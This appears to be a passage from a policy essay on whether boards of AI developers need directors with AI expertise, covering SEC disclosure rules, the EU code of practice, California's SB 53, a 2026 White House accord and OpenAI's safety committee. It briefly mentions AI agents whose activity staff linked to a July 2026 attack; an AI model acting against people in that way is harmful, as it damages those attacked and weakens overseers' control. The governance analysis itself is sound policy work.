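These reasons are sensible but not decisive. Managers also prepare the accounts, yet Congress still wanted investors to know whether a director could read them critically. A company with no expert on its board is unlikely to volunteer the fact, so under voluntary disclosure investors remain unsure about the boards that most need attention. The final rules require companies to describe the cybersecurity expertise of the responsible managers, but not that of the directors who oversee them.

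The SEC's argument is weaker for an AI developer than for a supermarket chain, because cybersecurity supports a supermarket's business, whereas the model is the developer's main product and the source of the danger. But the shortage of independent candidates is worse in AI.

Lawmakers can require boards to have relevant knowledge, as they have done in banking. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to a rule that the risk committee of a large American bank holding company must include at least one person with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. European Union law requires a bank's board to have enough collective knowledge to understand the bank's activities and main risks. Since January 2025, it has also required the boards of financial firms to keep their knowledge of computer risks up to date, including through regular training. The evidence on bank boards is too mixed to show that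 such rules prevent disasters.

American securities regulators seem unlikely to do the same for AI. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose whether the board or one of its committees oversees how they use it. Only 15 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By the firm's summary, the proposal covered which directors are responsible for AI, but not what they know about it. Even so, SEC chairman Paul Atkins was unenthusiastic, saying that investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules", according to Nelson Mullins.

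### Rules written for AI

The table sets out the main AI rules that bear on developers' boards.

| Rule | Status | What it means for the board | AI knowledge required of directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | A supervisory board or other independent body oversees the management of severe risks | No |
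| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer publishes its governance practices; directors receive employees' safety reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California's approach | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | The developer must undergo safety audits | None reported |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An independent committee oversees audits and repairs | No |
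| Attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI | Binding on OpenAI | The SSC oversees safety; directors on both boards take legal training | No |

The EU code comes closest to addressing competence, but only for people below the board. Developers that sign it promise evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger being tested. It gives a doctorate or three years of relevant work as examples of suitable qualifications. It specifies responsibilities and resources for the body that oversees those teams, but no comparable qualifications. The resources include staff, money, information and computing power, so a safety committee could cite the code when asking for its own analysts. OpenAI has given this oversight role to the board of its Irish subsidiary, whose members can satisfy the code without knowing anything about machine learning.

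SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. Its most useful provision for directors requires a large developer to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could inform a board without technical expertise of dangers that managers might not pass on. But quarterly reporting can be too slow. If an OpenAI employee had used the channel on June 27, 2026, when staff linked the agents' activity to a cyber evaluation, the company could have waited until well after the July attack to tell the directors.

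Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions no qualification for directors in its summary of the state laws. It notes that Illinois has gone further than California by requiring safety audits.

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. The one-page document describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Each company promises to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports and make sure staff fix any problems, according to the text in The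 Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

This assigns the committee a technical judgement without calling for members with technical expertise. A lay director can check that staff have closed a ticket about a faulty monitor, but needs help to know whether the new monitor works. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out, the accord also leaves open how the committee should work and how it must respond to a serious finding. A company could presumably keep its promise by giving the job to its existing audit committee, even if all the members were accountants.

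The accord is equally vague about auditors. Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* that it does not specify who qualifies to carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors. Her point still matters for boards without an expert, because a lay committee has to trust its auditor more than an expert one does.

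Lawmakers have started to fill this gap for auditors but not for directors. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license outside organisations to check whether developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks, and would let the government revoke licences for poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, welcomed the bill, and OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lay directors could check an auditor's licence without understanding the tests, but the licence would not help them notice if the auditor had never examined the right system.

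### What OpenAI's agreements leave out

The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general give the SSC far more power than any of these laws gives a board committee, including the power to halt a release, but they set no technical qualification for its members. OpenAI could replace Kolter and Christiano with people who have no technical expertise without breaking the agreements, as long as the new members met the rules on board membership.

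The agreements require annual training only for directors who sit on both boards, and it covers only their legal duties. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver it. Kolter and Christiano are exempt because they each sit on only one board. The agreements do not require training in AI testing, even for the directors who would benefit most from it.

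The attorney general, meanwhile, may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The agreements therefore allow for the possibility that a lawyer overseeing OpenAI might need technical help, but they explicitly provide it only to the government. In September, the coalition asked OpenAI to choose its next Foundation-only director for expertise in overseeing safety as well as in philanthropy. OpenAI had no obligation to agree, but Christiano's appointment a few days later met the request.

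### What a disclosure rule would have to define

A rule modelled on section 407 could require each developer to disclose whether the committee overseeing risks from its models includes an AI expert and, if not, to explain why. Its effect would depend heavily on how it defined "AI expert".

| Choice in the definition | Effect on current boards |
|---|---|
| Does supervising AI researchers count, as supervising accountants does under section 407? | If so, Altman and Musk would probably qualify |
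| Does machine-learning research on any subject count? | If so, Alphabet could name Arnold, who used it to study proteins |
| Must the expert be independent of management? | If not, a rule covering the whole board would let Anthropic name Dario Amodei |
| Whose board must include the expert? | OpenAI's experts vote at the Foundation, so the PBC would have to answer "none" |
| How recent must the experience be? | A limit of three years would exclude people who last built a model before ChatGPT |

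The fourth choice would matter as soon as OpenAI sold shares to the public. The PBC would presumably be the listed company, and a rule about the PBC's own committees would not cover the SSC. The rule would need to cover any body that can stop a release, anywhere in the corporate structure.

The definition would also have to separate machine-learning expertise from safety expertise, since a company could otherwise satisfy it with someone who has never studied how models fail. The EU code's examples of qualifications for evaluators are a possible starting point, but they are probably too narrow for directors. They might exclude a drug regulator or a former commander of cyber operations who knows more about some of the dangers than a computer scientist does. A rule could avoid this problem by having companies describe each committee member's relevant work instead of answering yes or no.

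Experts might refuse to serve on boards if being named as experts exposed them to more lawsuits. The SEC anticipated this in 2003 by stating that naming someone as a financial expert does not increase that person's duties or liability, and it proposed the same protection for cybersecurity experts. A rule on AI experts would need a similar clause, especially while Delaware's cases on expert directors are inconsistent.

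A securities rule would also apply only to companies that report to the SEC. Anthropic now does, but the rule wouldn't cover OpenAI until a share sale. A state could cover both companies by adding the disclosure to the safety frameworks that large developers already have to publish.
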